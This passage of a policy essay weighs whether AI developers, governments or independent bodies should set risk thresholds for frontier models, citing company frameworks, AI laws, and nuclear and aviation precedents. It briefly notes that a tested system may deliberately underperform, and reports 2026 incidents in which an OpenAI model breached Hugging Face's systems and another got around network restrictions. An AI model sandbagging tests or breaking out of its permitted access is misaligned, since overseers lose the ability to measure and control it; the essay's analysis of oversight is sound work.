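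Douglas's dioxin case challenges this division because pathologists had to classify the slides before anyone could estimate a risk, and they could not leave the classification to regulators. MacGillivray and Betz answer that researchers can carry several versions of the data through the analysis. The dioxin researchers could have reported that between 9 and 27 of the 50 rats on the middle dose had tumours, and calculated the risk for each count.

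Hicks and colleagues reply that analysts still have to choose which models to compare, how many to include and which data to count as evidence. MacGillivray accepts that assessors can rarely analyse every source of uncertainty, and says that the effort should match the scale of the problem. But judging that scale requires some view of how much the possible harm matters, so his own method involves a value judgement. Even so, giving readers all three dioxin counts instead of only one lets them see how much the classification matters.

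Hicks and colleagues concede that MacGillivray's criticisms succeed against versions of the argument tied to hypothesis tests. They also try to answer his worry that scientists have no authority to impose their values on everyone else. Researchers, they say, could instead follow aims set by elected officials or a regulator's legal mandate.

### Publishing results and assumptions

In AI testing, this view would have evaluators publish their full results, uncertainty and assumptions, and leave the cutoff to someone else. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for the published part. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and began with benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. They want each report to say, among other things:

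- which results would show that a model has or lacks the capability
- which version of the model the testers used, and which safeguards were active
- how the testers elicited the model's abilities
- how many times they ran the test, and how uncertain the scores are
- how far human graders agreed with each other
- whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant

Many existing reports omit basic details about their methods. Some companies have reported results only for models with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if users bypassed them.

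The item about graders matters to the dispute over values because a reader who sees only a total score cannot tell whether the graders were strict or lenient about borderline answers. If the report adds that they disagreed about one answer in five, the reader knows that stricter grading might change the result. The reader would need the answers themselves to find out by how much, and some of those could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print a statement from it in the report. Their standard covers only the reporting, so a developer could follow all of it while describing a poor test.

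In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to list and justify the assumptions behind their tests. Outside experts would review the list, and developers would publish it where that was safe. Three of the assumptions apply to models that already exist. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these three for misuse by people, but think this is less likely for harm by an AI system acting on its own.

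| Assumption | Misuse by people | An AI system acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluators considered every relevant route to harm | They need to find every route that attackers could find | The system may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task | They need to understand the threat as well as attackers do | The system may succeed in a way no person would |
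| The testers drew out the model's full ability | They may need better access to the model than attackers have | The system may deliberately underperform |

Seven more assumptions are about forecasting future models. One is that warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently justify this assumption, because there is no method for predicting how much warning testers will get. When developers cannot justify their assumptions, they should limit their conclusions to the specific tests, and regulators could halt development.

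This proposal still requires value judgements. For high-risk systems, Barnett and Thiergart want development to stop unless the assumptions hold with "very high probability", and how high that should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. But reviewers could debate that standard separately from the score, as Jeffrey and MacGillivray would want.

### Assumptions that only the developer can see

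A long list of assumptions can make a conclusion much less certain than it looks. Suppose each of the ten assumptions has a 95 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all three about existing models are true is 86 per cent, and the chance that all ten are true is only 60 per cent. A reviewer who approved each assumption separately might overlook this.

Reporting every version of the analysis also becomes impractical. Ten choices with two reasonable options each produce 1,024 versions. A developer can use stored answers to recalculate some versions, such as those that differ only in how graders score a partial success, but others would require a new test with different prompts or participants. The developer will therefore report only some versions, and the choice of which to report can make a result look more or less stable than it is.

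Betz's conditional claims don't solve this problem. A developer might say that if its elicitation was adequate, the model lacks the capability. The claim may be well supported, but a regulator has to know how likely it is that the elicitation was adequate, and the developer knows far more about that than anyone else.

Suppose testers spend two weeks trying to get a model through a task, and its success rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent. They then stop because the release is due. Another week might have brought the rate to 7 per cent or to 20. By stopping, they accepted some risk of missing a danger in order to avoid a delay, whether or not they thought of it that way. The confidence interval around the 6 per cent does not include that risk, because it covers only variation between runs of the test as it stood when they stopped. A regulator who receives only the final figure and its interval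 cannot tell how much stricter a cutoff should be to correct for the decision.

If the testers publish the success rate for each day, an outsider can see that it was still rising. Reporting rules work well for choices like this, which the developer knows it has made, but less well for assumptions that nobody at the company noticed, such as a route to harm that never occurred to the evaluators. To find those, reviewers would need enough access to the model and the test records to design and run their own tests.

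## The case for letting developers set thresholds

The main argument for letting developers set thresholds is that they already have the access to models and test records that an outside reviewer would need, and they employ the people who trained the models and know how to draw out their abilities. Supporters add that developers see the results first, can correct a poor threshold within weeks, and are responsible for the product.

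### Knowledge, speed and responsibility

Developers can act on a result almost as soon as they have it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, reports that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on tests that were only a few days old. An outside regulator would first have had to obtain and check the results.

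Developers can also revise a threshold quickly. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four revisions between April and July 2026, three of which changed a capability threshold. The threshold for automated AI research changed twice. In July the company clarified that AI tools would not cross this threshold if they sped up research but other factors slowed it down, so that overall progress stayed level, because the company meant the threshold to capture a dramatic acceleration. A legislature might have needed a new law to make the same clarification.

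In 2024 Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because its best tests changed too often for its board to approve them first. If a company's board can't keep up, a government agency would probably find it even harder.

One argument for letting developers set thresholds is that whoever decides to release a model should answer for the consequences. A company that only has to meet a government's cutoff might stop looking for dangers once it passes. But responsibility encourages caution only if mistakes are costly to the company. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which is little compared with the harm from a biological attack. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests tying developers' financial obligations to how accurately they classify their models, which would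 make missing a danger more expensive for them.

### The industry's concession

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says the industry prefers capability thresholds to risk thresholds because the risks are still hard to estimate. Aviation regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, but AI developers have no comparable record, and their models may fail in new ways.

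This preference strengthens the case for developers, because measuring a capability takes technical skill and access to the model, while deciding how much risk society should accept takes neither. The Forum concedes that setting risk thresholds would mean "difficult discussions around normative tradeoffs", and it wants these to involve stakeholders from across the AI lifecycle. It names developers, deployers and regulators as actors in that lifecycle, but doesn't mention the public.

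The concession also applies to capability thresholds, because the Forum ties them to "unacceptable levels of risk to society". A company cannot choose that level without a view of what is unacceptable. If the wider discussion has to wait for reliable risk estimates, developers will make the trade-off alone until then.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU rules, uses a definition that includes an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Although this scale of harm is far smaller, the second document's upper two biological tiers repeat the High and Critical definitions from the first almost word for word. This suggests that OpenAI did not derive these capability thresholds from a particular amount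 of harm.

Kasirzadeh raised a similar problem with Anthropic's first policy, which defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. She asked what justified one figure over another, and who had the authority to choose it. A developer could argue that the definition should require more deaths, to put its model in a lower risk class. Anthropic now uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, without a number. This avoids an arbitrary figure but gives outsiders less to check.

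### Different limits at different companies

If technical knowledge determined the thresholds, companies with similar knowledge should choose similar ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both have a threshold for AI that takes over AI research, but they set it at different levels.

Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to speed up further. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires either a superhuman research agent or several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, so that a new generation of models takes a fifth as long. A threefold acceleration could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's fivefold requirement. Neither company derives its number from an estimate of harm.

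Companies also differ in how they plan to respond when a model reaches a threshold. If a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, OpenAI's framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and share policy recommendations with governments when a model reaches its threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind's biological threshold, quoted earlier, depends on how much expected harm a model adds, so its staff must also make judgements about events outside the company.

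These differences have some value, because companies can learn from each other's choices while the science is new. But the companies differ on what counts as too dangerous and what to do about it, and knowing a model well does not answer either question.

### Who decides inside the company

At OpenAI, staff describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, approves the description. The company sets formal thresholds for a capability only if the harm would be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from its list of capabilities because the risks did not fit these criteria. OpenAI made this decision about which harms matter for its framework before any test.

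OpenAI sets cutoffs for its automated tests in advance and calls them "indicative thresholds". They aren't decisive, because OpenAI's advisory group also considers other evidence, such as how reliable the tests were, and can ask for more research.

At Anthropic, in-house experts assess the risks and draft a report, and other staff look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officer also makes judgement calls about what the policy means. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its management, has some powers over the process.

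| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the evidence | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, which advises the chief executive or a delegate |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Trust must approve if the case relies heavily on risks from rivals' models | The chief executive can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse the decision |
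| Who changes the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, on the group's advice |
| When outsiders must review the case | When a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when the Trust asks | No fixed requirement |

This arrangement lets people who understand the evidence decide quickly. It also gives the chief executive, who is responsible for the company's commercial success, most of the authority over ordinary releases. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without their participation.

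Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report after the chief executive has approved it and have 30 days to comment, so their criticism may come too late to affect the original decision.

### When rivals influence the rules

A company that sets its own thresholds can revise them quickly, whether to correct a bad one or weaken a good one. Critics worry that commercial pressure will lead companies to weaken good thresholds, and some revisions support this worry.

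Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic (2026) announced a replacement, version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, saying it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The new policy no longer contains an unconditional promise to pause.

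In the current version of its policy, 3.4, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both limited to models that cross the automated-research threshold. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it will delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk, and its own precautions are worse than theirs. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause but doesn't promise one. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies, and without evidence about competitors it is free to continue.

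Anthropic says it ended its unconditional pledge because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued without strong protections, it argues, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this has not happened yet, so its decision rests on a forecast about competition, not on new evidence that its models had become safer. It made other changes because it had found fixed lists of safeguards for future models too rigid.

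Competition can be a legitimate reason to change a cutoff. If a rival has already released a similar model without safeguards, some of the harm will occur anyway. This reduces *M* in the earlier decision rule, the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model. If a developer considers a missed danger four times as bad as a false alarm, halving *M* raises the highest probability of danger it will accept from 20 to 33 per cent. It would then release the unchanged model from the earlier example, which had a 27 per cent probability of being dangerous.

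The difficulty comes when every developer reasons this way. Suppose one unguarded model would lead to 100 expected casualties a year and two would lead to 150. Each developer takes the other's release for granted and counts only the additional 50, even though restricting both models would prevent all 150. The collective action problem that Anthropic describes is therefore a good reason for common rules, and it weakens the case for letting each company set its own.

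Since April 2025, OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI argues that such a release raises risk in the world and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve.

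This provision is explicitly about competition, though it is narrower than Anthropic's change because it applies only after a rival has acted. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival sets a weak minimum. If the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could greatly weaken its own and still meet it. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

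Sometimes the published reasons for a change don't reveal what caused it. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security standard, the next level of protection, to withstand sophisticated insiders, meaning people with access who might steal a model. The company argued that a biological attack was more likely to involve many users getting around a model's safeguards than an employee stealing the model. That argument is reasonable, but an easier standard was also convenient, because Anthropic declared that same month that Claude Opus 4 might have crossed its biological threshold. An outsider cannot tell from the change log how much each consideration mattered.

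### Tighter rules after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026 went in the opposite direction. In July an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold.

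New evidence explains this change better than competition does. OpenAI had the results of the Astra tests, and Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the company learned from the breach that its safety assumptions were too weak. The new precautions were also expensive, with the monitoring requiring about 20 per cent additional computing, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Competition did play a part, since OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of preparing for similar developments outside the company.

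OpenAI changed its practices before it published a new framework. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and described the safeguards this required. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework update, in which OpenAI had said it expected to revise the framework again before any model became Critical. No new framework appears among the posts from 7 October to 9 November on its news page, *Safety*. OpenAI was still using the old levels on 5 November, when it rated another model, GPT-6 Cyber, as Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

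OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, gives the fullest account of the new practices and covers each stage from research to public release. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, describes a requirement for safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) throughout training. OpenAI accepted that these would slow its releases. It also disclosed that it had stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days after a model got around network restrictions on 20 September.

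These events support the claim that developers can act quickly, since OpenAI changed its training within weeks and accepted substantial costs. But it tightened its rules only after a model had broken into another company's systems. It also described the Critical safeguards in an announcement about the model they applied to, so it set the standard and judged the model against it at almost the same time.

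### Scores for risk tolerance

A stated limit on acceptable risk would make such revisions easier to judge, because outsiders could see whether a company had raised it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, checked twelve frameworks for such limits. It scored each company on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave quotations and reasons for every score.

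All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining their risk tolerance, the maximum risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. The researchers also found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors.

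The scores record only whether a commitment appears in a document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. The grading involved subjective judgement, and the criteria came from an earlier proposal that one of the researchers had led. The scores also predate Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's changes in the summer of 2026.

Developers can reply that a numerical limit is of little use while nobody can estimate the risks reliably. This explains part of the low scores, but the researchers would also have given credit for measurable conditions stated in words. And OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it now estimates the severity and probability of harm from biological, cyber and some other risks. It promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but gives no figure for those levels. OpenAI may be better placed than anyone to estimate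 the risk, but its expertise doesn't give it special authority to decide how much risk other people should bear.

Anthropic also thinks the best long-term system would probably have third parties, rather than developers, decide which developers must argue that their models are safe and whether their arguments are good enough. It suggests that, until such a system exists, auditors and standards organisations could review the arguments under voluntary agreements. If governments take on the task, Anthropic wants them to harmonise their standards of evidence so that countries do not compete by lowering them.

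## The case for letting governments set thresholds

Governments already limit the risk that aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators may impose on other people. Koessler and colleagues think regulators should eventually set risk thresholds for AI too, because regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. Until then, Koessler and colleagues want companies to set their own.

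### Costs that fall on other people

Supporters of government-set thresholds point to externalities, which are harms to people outside a transaction. If a test misses a danger, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

Suppose that a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm when everyone's losses count. Under the earlier decision rule, the developer should then restrict any model with more than a 1 per cent probability of being dangerous. But if the developer bears all the losses from a false alarm and only 4 per cent of the harm from a missed danger, a missed danger is only about four times as bad for the developer. It would then be in the developer's interest to release models with up to about a 20 per cent probability of being dangerous. Making developers pay for the harm would narrow this gap, but they cannot pay more than their assets cover.

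In *Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities*, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) use economic theory to make a similar argument about older industries. They criticise Norway's petroleum rules, which require oil companies to set their own criteria for acceptable accident risk. They conclude that criteria written by industry would not generally serve society as a whole.

Another argument for government is that the people at risk never agreed to bear the risk. A developer could hardly ask for the consent of everyone a biological attack might reach. Governments also impose risks on people who haven't individually agreed to them, but citizens can vote a government out and challenge a regulator in court. Koessler and colleagues mention consent only as one possible test of whether a risk is acceptable, and don't base their case on it.

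*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments decide how much harm of each type is tolerable, and that developers be required to show that their models stay within those limits.

### Three trade-offs

Koessler and colleagues describe three trade-offs that anyone who sets a risk threshold has to make.

One trade-off in setting a threshold is between harms and benefits, since larger benefits can justify accepting more risk. Maritime regulators have estimated how much benefit an activity should produce for each expected death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has a good safety record, and used company revenue to measure the benefit. This method would work less well for AI, because a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific advances.

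A regulator must also decide how the cost of safeguards should affect the level of risk it accepts. It can accept more risk where safeguards are expensive, or it can set an upper limit that applies whatever the cost and consider cost only when deciding how far below that limit companies must reduce risk.

The third is how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain, which means choosing between missed dangers and false alarms. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin when the harm would be severe or irreversible. The Dutch nuclear regulator makes its limit on the probability of an accident a hundred times stricter for each tenfold increase in deaths. The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an accident that kills 10 people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths.

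Governments have made these trade-offs very differently. According to a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the annual probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million in British rules on transporting dangerous substances to 1 in 100 billion in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* also found significant differences between EU countries. Germany, for example, did not assess the frequency of accidents.

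Some of this variation may reflect real differences in benefits and costs. But the figures give little reason to think that governments have found a correct technical answer that companies have missed. The stronger argument for letting governments set thresholds is that they have a better claim than companies to make the value judgement.

### Where one in a billion came from

*System Safety Assessments* (2024) revised the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) binding rules for aircraft systems, which require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe. The limit of one in a billion per flight hour, mentioned earlier, appears in separate FAA guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), and applies to each failure that would kill several people.

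British regulators worked out this number for Concorde, the supersonic airliner, beginning in the 1960s:

1. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused about 10 per cent of these accidents, so they wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible system failures that would be catastrophic.
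4. They divided the limit equally among those 100 failures, which gave one in a billion for each.

The 10 per cent was a rough estimate, and the regulators assumed 100 failures because adding up every hazard was impractical. They also made a value judgement when they used the existing accident rate to decide how safe a new aircraft should be. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and kept the number in 2024, reasoning that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

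A manufacturer can't satisfy the FAA with a calculation alone. Even a probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience suggests that the failure could happen. The manufacturer analyses the design, and the FAA decides whether the design complies before certifying the aircraft. The manufacturer therefore has a large part in assessing risk, but a public authority decides how much risk is acceptable.

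### Between the two nuclear limits

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two limits. A consultation draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), gives these figures for a member of the public:

| Risk of death per year | ONR's category | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 10,000 | Unacceptable | Consider a shutdown or other restriction unless the operator has no practicable way to reduce the risk soon and has a plan to reduce it later |
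| Between the two limits | Tolerable | Check that the operator has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable |
| Below 1 in a million | Broadly acceptable | Check that the estimate is credible, but do not seek further improvements |

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says its targets for accidents come from UK policy statements and arguments made at public inquiries about acceptable risk. This gives them a public origin that no AI developer's threshold has.

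The limits have no legal force. Operators may use other measures of risk, and the draft tells inspectors where to concentrate their attention. The law instead requires operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). According to ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, operators have to answer what more they could do to reduce the risk and why they shouldn't do it. They can refuse a safeguard only if the money, time or trouble it would take is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Whether a particular company can afford the safeguard doesn't matter.

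Suppose a safeguard would cost £2 million and prevent harm valued at £1 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under the British duty, an operator who left it out would have to argue that the cost was grossly disproportionate, and a ratio of two to one might not be enough.

A similar duty for AI could work before anyone has reliable estimates of the risk. A regulator could ask a developer why it had not tested a model for longer or restricted access to it, without first calculating the probability of an attack. But the duty would be harder to apply than in the nuclear industry. ONR normally accepts established good practice as evidence that an operator has done enough, but such practice is less helpful in new situations. Koessler and colleagues also report complaints that the principle is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

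Governments also could not simply copy the nuclear numbers. If 100,000 people near a plant each faced a one-in-a-million risk of death every year, one of them would die every ten years on average. If an AI model exposed all 8 billion people to the same individual risk, 8,000 would die every year on average. A limit for AI would therefore have to cover the total harm as well as the risk to each person. ONR covers total harm with a separate limit for accidents that kill 100 or more people. It treats the risk of such an accident as unacceptable above 1 in 100,000 a year and does not seek improvements below 1 in 10 million.

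### What AI laws leave to developers

The EU and California leave the choice of capability thresholds to developers, as described earlier, and so does New York.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who chooses the capability thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer |
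| Who oversees compliance | The European Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general; the state's emergency office receives incident reports | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

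The EU's legislators chose the compute threshold, and the Commission can change it without a new law. A developer whose model exceeds it must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as posing one.

The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories promise to write risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which they will treat a risk as acceptable. For the main risks, they must include at least one capability tier that the model has not yet reached. They must justify the criteria, allow a safety margin and proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable. But the code sets no numerical limit on uplift or the probability of harm.

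California's law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company that changes its framework significantly has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. The law does not require companies to use the same thresholds, so Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their different figures for the acceleration of AI research. It can also discourage companies from publishing ambitious promises, because they must then keep them.

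The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so courts could have decided whether a company had accepted too much risk. The final version dropped this prohibition and follows California's approach more closely.

These laws therefore mostly prescribe a process and leave the cutoff to the developer. The EU is a partial exception, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself, demand changes and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw the model from the market. It could use these powers against a developer whose criteria were too lax, even if it had not published a limit of its own. But none of the three laws requires a government to approve a model before its release, as the FAA does with aircraft designs.

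It is too early to know how strictly officials will enforce these laws. California's took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026. Its fines could be much larger than California's. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million.

These laws resemble the Norwegian system that Abrahamsen and Aven criticised, in which the state requires companies to write criteria but lets them decide the content. Norway's offshore regulator, Havtil, has also considered alternatives. Its *A practical approach to the use of risk acceptance criteria* discusses four approaches, one of which would extend the regulatory requirements.

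### Expertise and missing accident records

Governments usually know less about a new model than its developer does, but Koessler and colleagues point out that developers also lack important information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about potential attackers and about weaknesses in society's defences. Estimating the risk requires both kinds of information.

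Governments can decide how many deaths are too many without knowing how a model works, but they need expertise to check whether a company has stayed within the limit. Companies have an incentive to produce low estimates of risk, so regulators might have to make their own. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that companies could be required to ask a different expert about each stage of an attack. An expert who estimated only the chance of acquiring the materials, for example, would find it harder to steer the final result. The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute described earlier show that a government body can acquire some of the necessary expertise.

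The industry also cites the lack of accident records, which is a more serious difficulty. Concorde's regulators started from a known accident rate. Nuclear analysts can't observe a plant for 100,000 years to check ONR's limit for large accidents, but they can estimate the risk by combining the failure rates of individual parts and safety systems. AI developers can't yet reliably measure an accident rate or estimate one from the failure rates of components. Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI because the technology changes so quickly.

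Suppose a government applied ONR's upper limit to biological attacks that kill 100 or more people, and people attempted one such attack a year. The limit would then allow a model to raise the chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000. The uplift trial described earlier, with 100 novices in each group, would usually miss an increase from 20 to 30 per cent. No trial of a realistic size could show directly that a model met the limit.

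The lack of accident records is a good reason not to make a precise risk threshold legally decisive yet, as Koessler and colleagues agree. They want governments and companies to improve the risk estimates by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. But developers don't have accident records either, so the lack of records is not an argument for leaving the decision to them.

### Slow revision and political pressure

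The FAA took 36 years to replace its 1988 guidance on aircraft systems. An AI capability threshold left unchanged for that long would be useless, given how often companies have revised theirs. California's technology department has to recommend updates each year to some of the definitions in SB 53, but the legislature would still have to pass them.

Slow revision is less of a problem for a risk threshold. The one-in-a-billion threshold for aircraft has lasted through decades of new designs because it limits how often people die, whatever the technology. A legislature could set the acceptable risk for AI in a law that rarely changes, and let a regulator revise the capability thresholds and test cutoffs through guidance. Someone would still have to work out which capabilities would push the risk above the limit, and the evidence is thinnest for that step.

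Governments can also change their policies quickly for political reasons. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the US government before developing models above a compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. An elected government may loosen a limit because voters want it to, because companies lobby for it, or because it wants to stay ahead of another country. This last reason resembles the competitive pressure on developers.

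Regulators can be too cautious as well. The public is more likely to blame them for an accident than for a useful product that never appeared, so they may give too little weight to false alarms. Their incentives are therefore better than companies' mainly where the harm falls on outsiders, and less reliably better where caution would deprive the public of a large benefit. Requiring a regulator to publish its reasons and letting people challenge them would help with both problems.

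### Deciding for people in other countries

Nuclear regulators can concentrate on people who live near a plant. In the United States, they consider the risk to individuals within one mile and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler and colleagues say that an AI threshold may need to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies offer their models globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system.

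This weakens a government's claim to legitimacy, since someone in Kenya cannot vote in California. A government might also accept a risk because its own economy gets most of the benefits while other countries suffer much of the harm. The same externality makes companies poor judges of acceptable risk. Raman and colleagues add that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poorer one.

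Countries can sometimes agree on common limits. The FAA's categories and probabilities for aircraft failures match those of the EU's aviation regulator, and many countries and industries use the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. Without such an agreement on AI, even a strict government could protect its citizens only partly. It could keep a dangerous model off its own market, but if a developer elsewhere published the model's weights, an attacker could run it in any country.

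## The case for giving the task to independent bodies

Companies earn money when a test clears their models, and governments often lack the staff to check the result before release. Supporters of independent bodies therefore want a separate group of experts to set the cutoffs, or at least to apply them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that private auditors would spare society from having to trust companies to check themselves or depend on governments alone for expertise and speed. Auditors can also work across borders. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments endorse the same auditing standards and share the power to appoint the board that oversees them, which would partly address the worry that one country decides for the rest.

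### What each kind of body decides

Independent bodies differ in how much of the four tasks described earlier they take on: accepting a level of risk, setting the cutoff, running the test and judging the result.

A standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes rules about what counts as an adequate test but does not test models. A private auditor works under contract to a developer and judges whether the developer's safety claims are justified. A licensed verification organisation does similar work but needs approval from a government agency or another oversight body. State institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belong to governments but are not regulators. They test models and report what they find.

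None of these roles normally includes the power to stop a release. The UK institute's test of Mythos Preview, for example, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy.

### Three designs from 2026

Brundage and colleagues published their auditing proposal in January. In September, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) described how outside evaluators could work inside a developer's offices. In November, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) presented a design for licensed bodies.

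| | Auditing (January) | Embedded assessment (September) | Licensed verification (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The company for now, under standard terms meant to stop it shopping for a lenient auditor | The company, by agreement with the evaluator | The administrator of a common fund |
| What the evaluator can see | Model internals, training, records and staff, in proportion to the assurance sought | Whatever employees who do similar work can see | Whatever an approved evaluation plan requires |
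| Whether it sets the cutoff | Partly: it can define success and failure in its own tests | No: it examines the company's safeguards and practices | No: it checks against requirements that lawmakers and standards bodies write |
| Who can overrule it | Arbitrators settle disputes, and an "auditor of auditors" can withdraw accreditation | The company decides how to respond, and serious concerns go to its board | A second panel reviews disputed findings, and regulators and courts decide what follows |

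Auditors have the most influence over cutoffs in the January design. Brundage and colleagues want them to choose the metrics, decide how to draw out a model's abilities, and define success and failure, instead of confirming the results of tests the company picked. They recommend that auditors register these choices before seeing any results. In the earlier biology test example, an auditor could then choose a cutoff of 67 or 44.

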